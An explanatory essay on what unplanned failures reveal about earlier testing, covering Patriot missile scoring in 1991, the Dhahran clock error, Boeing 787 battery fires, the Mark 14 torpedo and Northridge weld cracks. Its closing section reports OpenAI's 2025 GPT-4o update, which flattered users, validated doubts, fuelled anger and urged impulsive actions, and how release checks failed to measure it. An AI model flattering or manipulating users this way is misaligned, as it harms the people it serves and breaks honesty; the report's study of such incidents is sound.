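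The House Committee on Government Operations investigated Patriot in 1992, and its *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* reports that Patriot units launched at least 45% of their 158 interceptors at debris or false targets. No test had included a missile that broke up on the way down, so that condition had a test share of zero in the gap formula, and nobody could have reweighted the range results to allow for it. Engineers learned about the breakups during the war, and the Army changed Patriot's software six times between August 1990 and February 1991.

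### How the Army gathered its evidence

A PAC-2 interceptor flies up the Scud's expected path, explodes when its own small radar detects something close, and throws about 1,000 metal pellets forwards. The pellets are likely to destroy a warhead only within 5 to 10 metres. An interceptor that finds no target blows itself up as a safety measure, so television viewers saw a flash in the sky either way. Defense One's *In Ukraine, A New Chance to Judge the Patriot Missile* (2023) reports that the first claimed hit, on 18 January 1991, involved no Scud, only a false target that interference from nearby jets had created on the radar.

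The crews' instruments were little better. If an interceptor exploded at about the expected moment, the control station displayed a "probable kill". But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a kill, and the computer would still record a success. Because the pellets spread out as they fly, about one thirty-sixth as many would hit the warhead at that distance.

Recordings of the radar data would have helped, but Patriot had no built-in recorder. Portable recorders existed, but American commanders decided against them for fear that they would shut the system down. The Israelis attached recorders to a few units late in the war. Without a recorder, a crew could keep the radar data only by pressing a button to print them during the attack. Hildreth found such printouts for only about a fifth of the warheads the Army claimed to have destroyed.

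That left evidence on the ground, which one Army engineer spent 5 days in February and 19 in March 1991 looking for in Saudi Arabia. He covered about a third of the engagements there and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, by which time people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. Where nobody had reported damage, the Army took this as evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. That inference is reasonable in a city, but many of these Scuds had come down in the desert, the sea or thinly populated areas. Some may also have been duds. The House committee noted that some Scuds broke up and landed as duds or burned only partly even though no Patriot had engaged them, which the Army would have counted as signs of a kill if a Patriot had fired.

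The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that an officer at its air defence school had compiled from telephone calls. Some units had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer told auditors that he had kept the spreadsheet to follow events and never meant it as an analysis of performance.

### From 96% to 59%

| Date | Official success rate | Basis |
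|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | 96% | 45 of the 47 Scuds at which Patriots fired |
| May 1991 | 69% | 80% of 28 in Saudi Arabia, 50% of 16 in Israel |
| April 1992 | 59% | 70% of 28 in Saudi Arabia, 40% of 16 in Israel |

Sullivan and colleagues calculated the two later percentages by combining the Army's rates for each country with their own estimates of the number of engagements. The March figure included only Scuds that a Patriot had fired at, so it excluded the one that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, where the battery never fired. The Army later counted that attack as a failure.

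The 59% corresponds to about 26 successes. The Army believed that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead in 22 of them and had pushed the Scud off course or weakened its explosion in the other four. It had high confidence in only about 11 of those 22, or a quarter of all engagements.

The success rate was lower in Israel, where investigators examined impact sites soon after each attack. Raytheon and the Army said the interceptors had easier angles of approach in Saudi Arabia, but Postol saw no sign of this in the videos he studied. Closer inspection in Israel is at least as good an explanation, because it would have found explosions of the kind the Army missed in Saudi Arabia. Israeli assessments were lower still. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two more. Moshe Arens, Israel's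 defence minister during the war, told The Independent that its effect had been "minuscule and, in fact, meaningless".

In September 1992 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the engagements in which the Army had high confidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements, or about four. This included recovered Scuds with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in them, and radar data showing that the Scud slowed sharply and debris appeared after the interceptor exploded. Another 16%, or about seven, had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close.

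GAO's 9% shows how little of the 59% the Army could document. Patriot's true success rate could have been higher, because a warhead that exploded harmlessly over the desert with no recorder running would have left no evidence. Hildreth found only one claimed kill with credible data at every step, but likewise left open the possibility that better evidence would vindicate the Army. Still, people have often read the 9% as Patriot's success rate, and the House committee wrote that a strong case could be made that Patriots hit only 9% of the warheads they engaged.

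### Scoring the war from news video

Postol first challenged the official figures by comparing the damage in Israel before and after Patriot arrived there. The damage was greater afterwards, and although the difference could have been due to chance, it was hard to reconcile with a success rate of 96%. He then turned to the films that news crews had shot from hotel roofs. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), he and George Lewis, also of MIT, looked for misses so large that even poor film could show them.

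A news camera takes 30 frames a second. At the height where many interceptions took place, a Scud moved at about two kilometres a second, so it travelled about 70 metres between frames. Call the distance it appears to travel on film J. Lewis and Postol found the first frame that showed an interceptor's fireball and measured the distance from the centre of the fireball to the Scud's warhead, in units of J. Call that number N. The interceptor had exploded at some unknown moment since the previous frame, and in that time the warhead had moved by one jump at most. For any N above 1, the true miss distance d must therefore satisfy

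$$d \ge (N-1)\,J$$

A camera that films the Scud at a slant makes J look shorter than it was, which lowers the bound and makes it more conservative. Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only when N was at least 3. In a side view at that height, this meant a miss of at least 140 metres, when the interceptor needed to come within 10. Lower down, the Scud slowed and J fell to about 33 metres, but the smallest clear miss would still have been about 66 metres. They had no close calls to judge, because in every case either N was at least 3 or the fireball covered the warhead.

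The clearest films showed 32 interception attempts on up to 17 Scuds. Of these attempts, 24 were clear misses, and in the other eight the fireball covered the warhead. The fireballs were 50 to 400 metres across, far wider than the area in which the pellets could destroy a warhead, so Lewis and Postol treated these eight only as possible hits and looked at what happened next. For 12 other Scuds, no film showed the interceptor and the Scud together, so they relied mostly on what happened on the ground.

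| Evidence | Engagements |
|---|---|
| Flash or extensive damage at the ground | 19 |
| Only clear misses, with the impact not on film | 4 |
| Fireball covered the warhead, with no flash seen at the ground | 4 |
| Interceptors launched too late to reach the Scud | 1 |
| Flash at the ground, but possibly outside the defended area | 1 |

They scored the first 28 as failures, left the last open and found no confirmed warhead kill. Two of the 29 may be duplicates, so the films cover 27 to 29 engagements, or 61% to 66% of the total. The scores are least certain for the four engagements in which a fireball covered the warhead and nobody saw a flash. In one of these, the warhead landed as a dud, which the Army credited to Patriot. Lewis and Postol replied that pellets could hardly have reached the fuse, which sat behind the explosive, without detonating it. They also cited an Israeli source who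 said the fuse was defective and had not been damaged. Sullivan and colleagues had no independent information on this.

### Why both scores cannot be right

Postol had earlier tried a statistical argument in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992), his testimony to the House committee. He had film of about 25 misses and one hit, possibly on a fuel tank. The Army was then claiming a success rate of 80% in Saudi Arabia. With three interceptors fired at each Scud, each interceptor would have needed a 42% chance of hitting, since 1 − 0.58³ is about 0.8. At that rate, about 11 of the 26 filmed attempts should have been hits, and the odds against exactly one hit are about 60,000 to 1. Even at a success rate of 40%, the odds are about 17 to 1. These calculations assume that the filmed attempts were a random sample and that the interceptors succeeded or failed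 independently of one another.

The physicists' panel found an argument that doesn't depend on either assumption. An overall success rate of 59% in 44 engagements means 26 successes and 18 failures, but Lewis and Postol found 28 failures among the filmed engagements alone. Even if Patriot had succeeded in every unfilmed engagement, there would have been ten more failures than the 59% rate allows.

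The panel then removed the doubtful cases. Excluding two possible duplicates left 26 failures, and keeping only those with a flash or extensive damage at the ground left 19, still one more than the Army allowed. The Army might have counted two of these as successes because it believed Patriot had deflected the Scud, which would leave 17. But Patriot would then have had to succeed in all but one of the other 25 engagements to stay within the Army's limit. If each had the Army's 59% chance of success, the odds against that would be about 30,000 to 1.

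The total of 44 engagements is uncertain by about two. If there were 46, a success rate of 59% would allow 19 failures, and the strictest version of the argument would no longer show an arithmetic contradiction. That rate would still require an extraordinary run of successes off camera, and the version of the argument with 26 failures does not depend on the exact total.

### The objections

The Army and Raytheon said that news video could not show whether a Patriot had succeeded. Analysts at White Sands had reached that conclusion after reviewing 140 tapes, in a report that the panel called "cursory at best". The analysts had worked mostly from edited newscasts, while Lewis and Postol had sought out uncut tapes. The Army used none of the video to score engagements, and only one of the critics tried to analyse it himself.

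That critic was Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argued that a well-timed interceptor explodes just in front of the Scud, which then flies past before the camera takes its next frame, so a perfect interception would look like a miss. He was right about this, but the effect accounts for an apparent miss of at most the distance the Scud travels between frames, and the clear misses were at least three times that distance. Zimmerman's own analysis judged distances by the size of the fireball, which he assumed was about 9 metres wide. In 1993 he withdrew the analysis and accepted that the fireballs on film were much larger.

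Critics also noted that film flattens three dimensions into two. An interceptor that passed beside a Scud's path can appear to be on it, so film can make a miss look like a hit but not the reverse. Another objection was that when units fire three interceptors at each Scud, two of the three will miss even if the defence is perfect. That is a fair criticism of counting individual interceptors, so the panel compared whole engagements.

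Zimmerman's later objection was more serious. He suggested that the bright object in the films might be part of the missile's body, in which case Lewis and Postol had been tracking the wrong thing. The panel answered by comparing fall times. From about 11 kilometres up, a warhead should reach the ground in about 10 seconds, and a tumbling fuel tank in 25 to 50. The objects that Lewis and Postol timed took 11.8 seconds on average. However, the panel rejected their explanation that air friction made the warhead glow and thought something must have been burning. One of its six members, O'Dean Judd, still had reservations about whether the bright object was the warhead, though he supported the overall conclusions.

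The flashes at the ground might also have had another cause, such as leftover fuel or the force of the impact. But the Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriot engaged. Any other intact warhead that reached the ground must have exploded, so a camera that followed one down should have recorded a flash. The clearest group of films shows a flash in all nine such cases. The one known dud on film produced no flash.

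Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, argued from common sense that something must have prevented a catastrophe, because dozens of Scuds had fallen near cities. If Patriot had been the reason, damage in Israel should have decreased once the system arrived. Neither Postol's comparison nor a more detailed study by three physicists, including Lewis, found such a decrease.

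Critics answered the panel in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, arguing that Lewis and Postol's criteria for success virtually guaranteed a 100% failure score. This objection has some force for the four Scuds that came through a fireball and produced no visible flash, since Lewis and Postol scored them on the absence of signs that the warhead had broken up, but little for the 19 Scuds that exploded or did extensive damage. The critics also said the dispute no longer mattered because engineers had since rebuilt much of the system. The panel had already agreed that the Gulf results could not be applied to the newer versions.

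The panel had reviewed Lewis and Postol's method without repeating their measurements, and the Army's score for each Scud remained secret. In 1994 the American Physical Society, which had set up the panel, offered to combine the films with the Army's data. The Pentagon replied that another review would add little. The panel's conclusion that Patriot did very poorly is still much better supported than the Army's 59%, because the Army's method counted missing evidence as success. The films leave out at least a third of the engagements, so they cannot show that Patriot destroyed no warheads.

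The panel drew three lessons.

- The office that runs a weapons programme and the manufacturer should not be the only ones to judge how the weapon did in a war. The Army's assessment team had consisted of nine officials, from the Patriot office and related ones, with the help of three to nine Raytheon employees.
- An army should send technical staff with a new weapon whose main job is to collect data, because the operators have no time for it in combat.
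- An army should treat a complex weapon's first combat as an extension of its testing, since realistic wartime conditions are often impossible to create beforehand.

### Dhahran

The cause of Patriot's worst failure was much easier to establish. On the evening of 25 February 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, which was protecting the area, did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced this to the battery's computer.

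When the radar detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where the missile should be a moment later and searched only that area, called the range gate. If the object was there, the system kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second since it was switched on, and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. Binary cannot represent one tenth exactly, and the computer kept only 24 bits of it, which lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every count. At 36,000 counts an hour, the error grew steadily, and the range gate shifted further and further.

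| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

When the range gate, the area the radar searched for the missile, was off by 137 metres, the Scud was at its edge and the system could no longer track it. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate was off by nearly 700 metres.

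Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and to move every few hours so that the enemy could not find it. In that use, the clock would never have drifted far enough to matter. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in permanent positions and left them on. More testing of the expected kind would not have exposed the fault. Even in a hundred one-hour tests, the clock would have started at zero each time. A single day-long test would have been enough, and the Army did run an endurance test after the war.

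The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, had received Israeli data on 11 February showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50%, the point of failure, after 20 hours, but nobody did the calculation. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. On 16 February they included a correction in a new version of the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

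GAO found that the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reported, citing Army documents, that it had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be correct if the software took two days to get from where it arrived to the battery.

Nobody seriously disputes this explanation. GAO's auditors checked the Army's findings against the software and recalculated the errors, and anyone with the software could do the same. A single event was enough to establish the cause because the fault was in the arithmetic and occurred every time a battery ran long enough.

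### Patriot since 1991

The Army later gave Patriot new electronics and a new interceptor, PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it directly. In 2017 flight tests, the Army's interceptors again hit every target, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. There were five targets (three short-range ballistic missiles, one medium-range ballistic missile and one cruise missile). With so few targets, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 45%.

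Combat scores have been harder to find. The Defense One article, published in May 2023, credits the upgraded system with several hits on short-range missiles and drones, but says it also missed several targets and mistakenly shot down American and allied aircraft. The author had led the House committee's investigation in 1992, so he was not a neutral judge either. He was confident that the new version was better but still doubted how well it worked. He quoted a 2018 review by the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, who had not yet seen convincing unclassified evidence that Patriot had ever intercepted a long-range ballistic missile in combat.

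When the article appeared, Ukraine had just received its first Patriots. The author expected Ukrainian forces, like the Israelis in 1991, to be well placed to check each "probable kill" against debris on the ground, and urged American officials to score the system accurately this time.

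## When an unplanned event settles the question

One Scud at Dhahran exposed Patriot's clock fault beyond serious dispute, but people argued for years about Patriot's success rate in roughly 44 engagements during the same war. Much of the difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. An observer updates a belief by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio.

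### How much one event can weigh

Suppose a new interceptor hits its target in its first wartime use. Its maker claims a 90% hit rate, and a sceptic thinks the true rate is 60%. The hit favours the maker's figure by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, so someone who thought the two figures equally likely should now be 60% sure of the maker's. Even a claim of 100% would be favoured by only 1.67 to 1, because the sceptic also expected a hit. A miss would be stronger evidence, favouring the sceptic by 0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1, and it would take four hits to outweigh it.

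The imbalance is much larger for failures that are supposed to be rare. Say the maker claims a failure rate of λ₀ per hour, a rival hypothesis puts it at λ₁, and k failures occur in t hours. If failures are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rival is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{k} e^{-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\,t}$$

One failure can outweigh a long and accurate test record. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio of the rival failure rate λ₁ to the claimed rate λ₀ by λ₁/λ₀, while time without a failure slowly reduces it. If the claim is one failure in 10 million hours and the rival figure is one in 100,000, a single failure favours the rival by 100 to 1. Running for 100,000 hours without a failure favours the claim by only about 2.7 to 1, and it takes about 465,000 such hours to cancel one failure.

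Poor scoring weakens the evidence from any event. If the interceptor's instruments report a hit after 90% of real hits but also after half of all misses, the chance of a reported hit is 86% for the better system and 74% for the worse one. The ratio of these chances is about 1.16, down from 1.5 with perfect scoring. If the instruments reported a hit every time, the ratio would be 1, and a reported hit would not help distinguish the two systems.

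### The Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 entered service in 2011 with two large lithium-ion batteries of eight cells each. On 7 January 2013 a mechanic in Boston found smoke and flames coming from the rear battery of a parked Japan Airlines 787, after the passengers had left. Nine days later the crew of an All Nippon Airways 787 over Japan received a battery warning, noticed an unusual smell and made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. Four passengers suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then grounded the American 787s, and other countries did the same.

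Press reports at the time, including one by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), compared two smoke events in under 100,000 flight hours with Boeing's prediction of fewer than one in 10 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), gives more exact figures. Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent, meaning that its pressure disc would burst and release its contents, about once in 10 million flight hours. Both incidents involved venting, and the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

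| True rate of venting | Events expected in 52,000 hours | Chance of exactly two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours (Boeing's estimate) | 0.0052 | about 1 in 74,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 0.52 | about 1 in 12 |

The record is about 6,000 times more likely under the higher rate than under Boeing's figure. An engineer who had been 99.9% sure of Boeing's figure, with the higher rate as the only alternative, should have been about 14% sure of it after seeing the record.

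The result hardly depends on the choice of one in 100,000, though it is fair to object that nobody had proposed that rate before the fires and that a rate picked afterwards will always fit well. Someone who spread their belief evenly, on a log scale, over every rate from one in 10 million to one in 1,000 would still find the record about 4,000 times more probable than under Boeing's estimate. The assumption that the two events were independent matters more. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) suggests that cold may have contributed, since both happened in January. If the two fires count as one event with a shared cause, the ratio drops to about 60 to 1. That would still lower someone's confidence in Boeing's figure from 99% to about 62%.

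The estimate had rested on thin evidence. Mike Sinnett, Boeing's chief engineer for the 787, told reporters that it drew on other types of battery and on the experience of the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, with "14,000 cells and millions of operating hours", according to AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (2013). Those were industrial cells of a similar design, and none had failed. An aircraft carries 16 cells, so if Boeing's figure covered both batteries, supporting it would take about 480 million cell-hours without a failure, by the rule of three. If "millions" meant ten million cell-hours, the record was compatible with a rate as high as one venting in about 210,000 flight hours, almost 50 times the claimed rate. The NTSB also found no documented comparison between the industrial cells' working conditions and the 787's. Cells on the ground, for example, do not experience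 changes of altitude.

Boeing also assumed that a short circuit in one cell would stay in that cell. It based this assumption mainly on a November 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a fully charged pre-production battery. The cell vented smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. After the fires, investigators in both countries repeated the nail test.

| Tester | Battery case grounded, as on the aircraft? | Temperature | Did the failure spread to other cells? |
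|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | about 10–15°C | No |
| Japanese investigators | No | 30°C | No |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| NTSB | No | 70°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 70°C | Yes |

The Japanese investigators thought it very likely that the first cell swelled, melted its insulation and touched a metal bar, which let a large current flow through the grounded case. The resulting arcs heated the other cells. The table does not perfectly isolate the effect of the ground wire, because each row is a single test and the grounded batteries were also connected to their charger. But it does show why the 2006 result could not be applied to the aircraft. In the gap formula, the installed battery's conditions had a test share of zero.

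The fires showed that the estimated venting rate was far too low and that a failure could spread between cells, but not what had started the short circuits. The NTSB found possible sources, such as wrinkles in the cell windings and debris from welding, but the Japanese investigators could not identify the mechanism. Boeing therefore redesigned the battery to reduce the chance of a short circuit, insulated the cells from one another, and put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013.

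### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the American submarine force's main torpedo when the Pacific war began in December 1941. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had designed and tested it at its own station in Newport, Rhode Island. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, traces its failures to three faults: it ran too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early, and its contact exploder often failed when the torpedo hit a ship. Matthews finds that the Navy took 21 months to correct all three, partly because they hid one another.

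ibiblio's *Torpedoes*, by the Bureau's own historians, describes how peacetime testing missed the first fault. Newport checked depth with a recorder that measured water pressure. The pressure at the recorder's intake was not the true pressure at that depth, and the torpedo's depth control had the same kind of error. The two instruments therefore agreed, and more shots at Newport would not have revealed the fault. For test shots, the staff replaced the explosive with a lighter head so they could recover the torpedo, and the weight difference grew as the Bureau increased the explosive charge. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and nobody checked how far under they went. The station occasionally fired through nets, which would have shown the true depth, but nets hung unevenly in a current and the staff trusted the recorder.

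The magnetic exploder was meant to detonate a torpedo under a ship's keel, where the explosion does the most damage. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two live shots fired at an old submarine before the war. One torpedo passed underneath without exploding, and the other sank the submarine. One success in two is compatible with any true success rate from about 1% to 99%.

Submarine captains soon complained that carefully aimed torpedoes were missing. The Bureau was reluctant to accept this. Its historians attribute the reluctance to misplaced confidence in its earlier work and contradictory reports from the fleet, not to a cover-up. Matthews judges the Bureau more harshly and warns developers against blaming operators for faulty hardware without a thorough investigation. In the summer of 1942, the head of the fleet ordered new test firings through nets. They showed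 that the torpedoes ran an average of 10 feet too deep, and on 1 August the Bureau told crews to correct for the error.

With the depth corrected, more torpedoes reached their targets, and the exploder's faults became visible. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific submarines, collected his captains' reports of premature explosions, along with decoded Japanese messages that described them. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the magnetic exploders were switched off on his recommendation on 24 June 1943, which left only the contact exploder.

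A month later USS Tinosa met the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a tanker of more than 19,000 tons. The Submarine Force Museum, which quotes the captain's patrol report, dates the attack to 24 July and says that two of the first four torpedoes exploded and stopped the ship. According to NavSource, the captain, Dan Daspit, then fired nine torpedoes at the motionless tanker between 10:09 and 11:31, and his crew examined the remaining ones between shots. None sank the ship, and he saved the last torpedo for the base to inspect. Accounts of the whole attack differ, with NavSource counting two working torpedoes out of 15 and RealClearHistory's *U.S. Struggled With Faulty Torpedoes in WW II* (2019) counting 12 hits and one explosion.

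The disagreement hardly affects the conclusion. Even if half of all well-aimed torpedoes failed, nine failures in a row would happen only once in 512 such attacks. Most of the usual explanations also don't apply, because the target was not moving, the crew heard torpedoes strike, and the magnetic exploder was off.

Inspectors at Pearl Harbor could not find what was wrong with the torpedo Daspit had saved, because the fault appeared only on impact. Lockwood therefore ordered planned tests. On 31 August a submarine fired three torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. One failed to explode, and Commander Charles Momsen dived to it, helped recover it and took the exploder apart, according to WW2DB's *31 Aug 1943*. Lockwood's staff also dropped dummy warheads with live exploders from a crane onto steel plates 90 feet below, so that they hit at the speed of a torpedo. About seven in ten exploders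 failed when they hit squarely, and about half as many failed when they hit at an angle.

The torpedoes failed because a square hit at 46 knots bent the guides of the firing pin before the pin could strike the detonator. The textbook shot, at right angles to the target's side, was therefore the most likely to fail. Until they had stronger, lighter pins, captains could aim to hit at a slant.

### The Northridge earthquake

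The earthquake that struck Northridge, in Los Angeles, on 17 January 1994 tested thousands of buildings at once. Engineers had considered welded steel frames among the safest structures in an earthquake. The beams were supposed to bend permanently near the columns and absorb energy without breaking. Laboratory tests at Berkeley around 1970, in which sample joints were bent back and forth, had supported this expectation. Building codes later accepted a standard joint, with the top and bottom of the beam welded to the column and its middle part bolted.

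No welded steel-frame building collapsed in the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and many looked undamaged. But when inspectors stripped the fireproofing from the joints, they found cracked welds in more than 100 buildings, and in some cases the cracks ran into the columns. Many joints had cracked while the beams had barely bent, although engineers had designed the beams to bend before the joints failed.

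The early tests had used smaller beams than builders were using by the 1990s. A more recent warning came in December 1993, a month before the earthquake, when Michael Engelhardt and A. S. Husain published tests in which several large joints of the standard type broke early. Their results were erratic, and some engineers had blamed such failures on poor welding, which was also an early explanation for the cracks in Los Angeles.

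The Federal Emergency Management Agency funded the SAC Joint Venture, a research programme by three engineering organisations that ran until 2000. Its laboratories built full-size joints to the old design and loaded them as an earthquake would, and the joints cracked much as they had in the buildings. Poor workmanship contributed to the cracking, but the programme found that the design made fracture likely even with competent welders.

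- The usual weld metal was brittle.
- Welders left a steel backing strip under the weld, which acted as a notch where cracks could start and made flaws hard to see.
- The shape of the joint concentrated stress at the weld, and deeper beams made this worse.
- Steel was often stronger than its specification, so the beam pushed harder on the weld before it began to bend.

The programme then tested replacements, including the "dogbone", which narrows the beam a short distance from the column so that the beam bends there instead of at the weld. American rules now require full-size tests of the joint types used in such frames. As with the torpedo, laboratory tests explained the fault, but only after the field event had shown researchers which fault to look for.

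### What makes an event decisive

Each of these failures had earlier warnings that settled nothing, and comparing them with the later events shows what the warnings lacked.

The first requirement is an outcome that fits only one explanation. A torpedo that missed in 1942 could have been badly aimed. Suppose a sound torpedo hits half the time and a faulty one 30% of the time. A miss then favours a fault by only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 to 1. A captain who was sure of his aim might have given the miss more weight, but the Bureau had no reason to share his confidence. Nine torpedoes fired at a motionless tanker left much less doubt.

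Weak evidence can accumulate if someone keeps a complete record. With the same invented rates, 30 hits in 100 shots would favour a faulty torpedo over a sound one by about 3,700 to 1, which is almost as strong as the evidence against Boeing's estimate from two fires in 52,000 hours. But this requires a count of every shot, including the successes, and a reliable estimate of how often sound torpedoes hit. The 787 had such a record because airlines log every flight hour. At Northridge, the evidence was cracks in the steel, which engineers could see only after removing the fireproofing. They later found similar cracks in buildings around San Francisco, probably caused by the 1989 earthquake, but had learned nothing about welds from that earthquake for almost five years because nobody had looked for the damage.

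Investigators also have to be able to reproduce the cause. In November 2006 a 787 development battery caught fire in a supplier's main building while the supplier was charging it for a test. Investigators suspected that one cell had short-circuited and another had then been overcharged, but they never established the cause. The battery's monitoring unit had not been directly connected to the charger, so Boeing could treat the fire as a charging problem. Its later safety assessment named overcharging as the only known way for a battery to vent with fire. The nail tests of 2013 were harder to dismiss because they produced the failure on demand and, just as usefully, did not produce it at 30°C when the case was ungrounded.

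Who judges the evidence matters most when the evidence needs interpretation. In 1938, half the torpedoes that a destroyer command fired in practice off Coronado, California, did not work properly, and many came up with mud on their heads from water 90 feet deep. The Bureau, which had designed, tested and certified the torpedo, sent an officer who gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud. Captains had their own reason to blame the torpedo, since the alternative was to blame their aim. The tests with a cliff and a crane did not depend on either side's word. The two agencies that investigated the 787 had no part in approving it, and both criticised the FAA's certification.

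An unplanned event can be useful even when the evidence from it is incomplete. The Northridge earthquake gave no reliable failure rate, and the 787's battery short circuits remain unexplained, but both justified design changes.

### Objections to learning from accidents

Accidents are not a random sample, because people investigate a product after it fails. Among enough products, some accurate claims will look bad by chance. Suppose an aircraft has 1,000 components, each with a true failure rate of one in 10 million hours. In 52,000 hours, about five of them should fail once, and a news story about any one of these would make an accurate estimate look badly wrong. But the chance that any of the 1,000 would fail exactly twice is only about 1.3%. Searching through many products therefore weakens the evidence from the 787 considerably but does not explain it away. This selection effect weakens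 the evidence from a single failure much more, so reproducing the cause matters more in that case.

Inspectors can also overcount damage after an event. After the Northridge earthquake, inspectors using ultrasonic testing counted many small flaws at the roots of welds as earthquake damage. The engineer Terrence Paret later argued that most of these flaws dated from construction. The larger cracks were real, but the share of joints reported as damaged was too high.

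A second objection is that hindsight makes causes look simpler and more obvious than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending much more likely than people who did not know. The missing ground wire in the 2006 battery test now seems an obvious omission, but the designers had to choose among many differences between the test and the aircraft, most of which may not have mattered. Investigators can guard against this bias by testing what their explanation predicts. If grounding helps a failure to spread, a grounded battery should burn and an ungrounded one should not. When the NTSB tested a hot ungrounded battery, it burned too, so an explanation based on the ground wire alone would have been too simple.

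In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), John Downer, a sociologist who studies how regulators assess dangerous technologies, examined how nuclear experts kept faith in their reliability calculations after the 2011 meltdowns in Japan. Defenders said that the calculations had not really been wrong, that they did not apply to other reactors, that the operators had broken the rules, or that the flaw was now fixed. He argues that institutions can use these defences to explain away almost any accident, which protects public confidence in their tests and keeps the accident from counting against the method that failed to foresee it.

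In the cases here, the Bureau's officer at Coronado and the engineers who blamed Californian welders used the third defence. A joint FAA and Boeing review of the 787, published in March 2014, called the aircraft "soundly designed" and said it had "met its intended safety level". That may be defensible for the whole aircraft, since nobody had died, but it is hard to defend for a battery that had vented far more often than its assessment allowed.

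Still, the defences are sometimes correct. Crews do mishandle weapons, and a lesson from one design may not apply to another, as the physicists who studied Patriot accepted for its later versions. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that airliners owe much of their reliability to decades of crashes and to designers who changed little at a time, so that each lesson still applied to the next aircraft. He argues that confidence in reactors cannot be built in the same way, because they have had few accidents and their designs differ in many ways. The same problem affects any system that changes quickly, including AI models, whose incidents often involve a version that is about to be replaced.

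One way to tell a sound defence from an evasive one is to check whether it makes a prediction that later events could count against. "We have fixed it" is such a prediction, and the 787's battery repair has already faced one test. On 14 January 2014, at Narita airport near Tokyo, a cell in a redesigned battery vented. The Japanese investigators counted it as the third event in under 250,000 flight hours. A rate of one event per 100,000 flight hours makes that record more than 80,000 times as likely as Boeing's original estimate does, so the redesign had not shown that venting was as rare as first claimed.

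Boeing had also promised that a failure would now do no harm, and this time the damage stayed inside the new enclosure. But a single contained failure is only 1.67 times as likely with a perfect enclosure as with one that works 60% of the time.

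## What AI incidents have shown about earlier tests

Investigators of AI incidents have an advantage over those who studied the Mark 14 torpedo or the Patriot, because a developer can store every word a model writes and every command it runs. But the developer owns those records and decides who may read them, and it may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads them.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

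On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. It flattered people more than the old version had, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each candidate version went through four kinds of check. Offline tests scored it on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to it to judge how it felt to use. Safety tests mainly looked at whether it would help malicious users. Finally, an A/B test gave it to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

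OpenAI's update generally did well in offline tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

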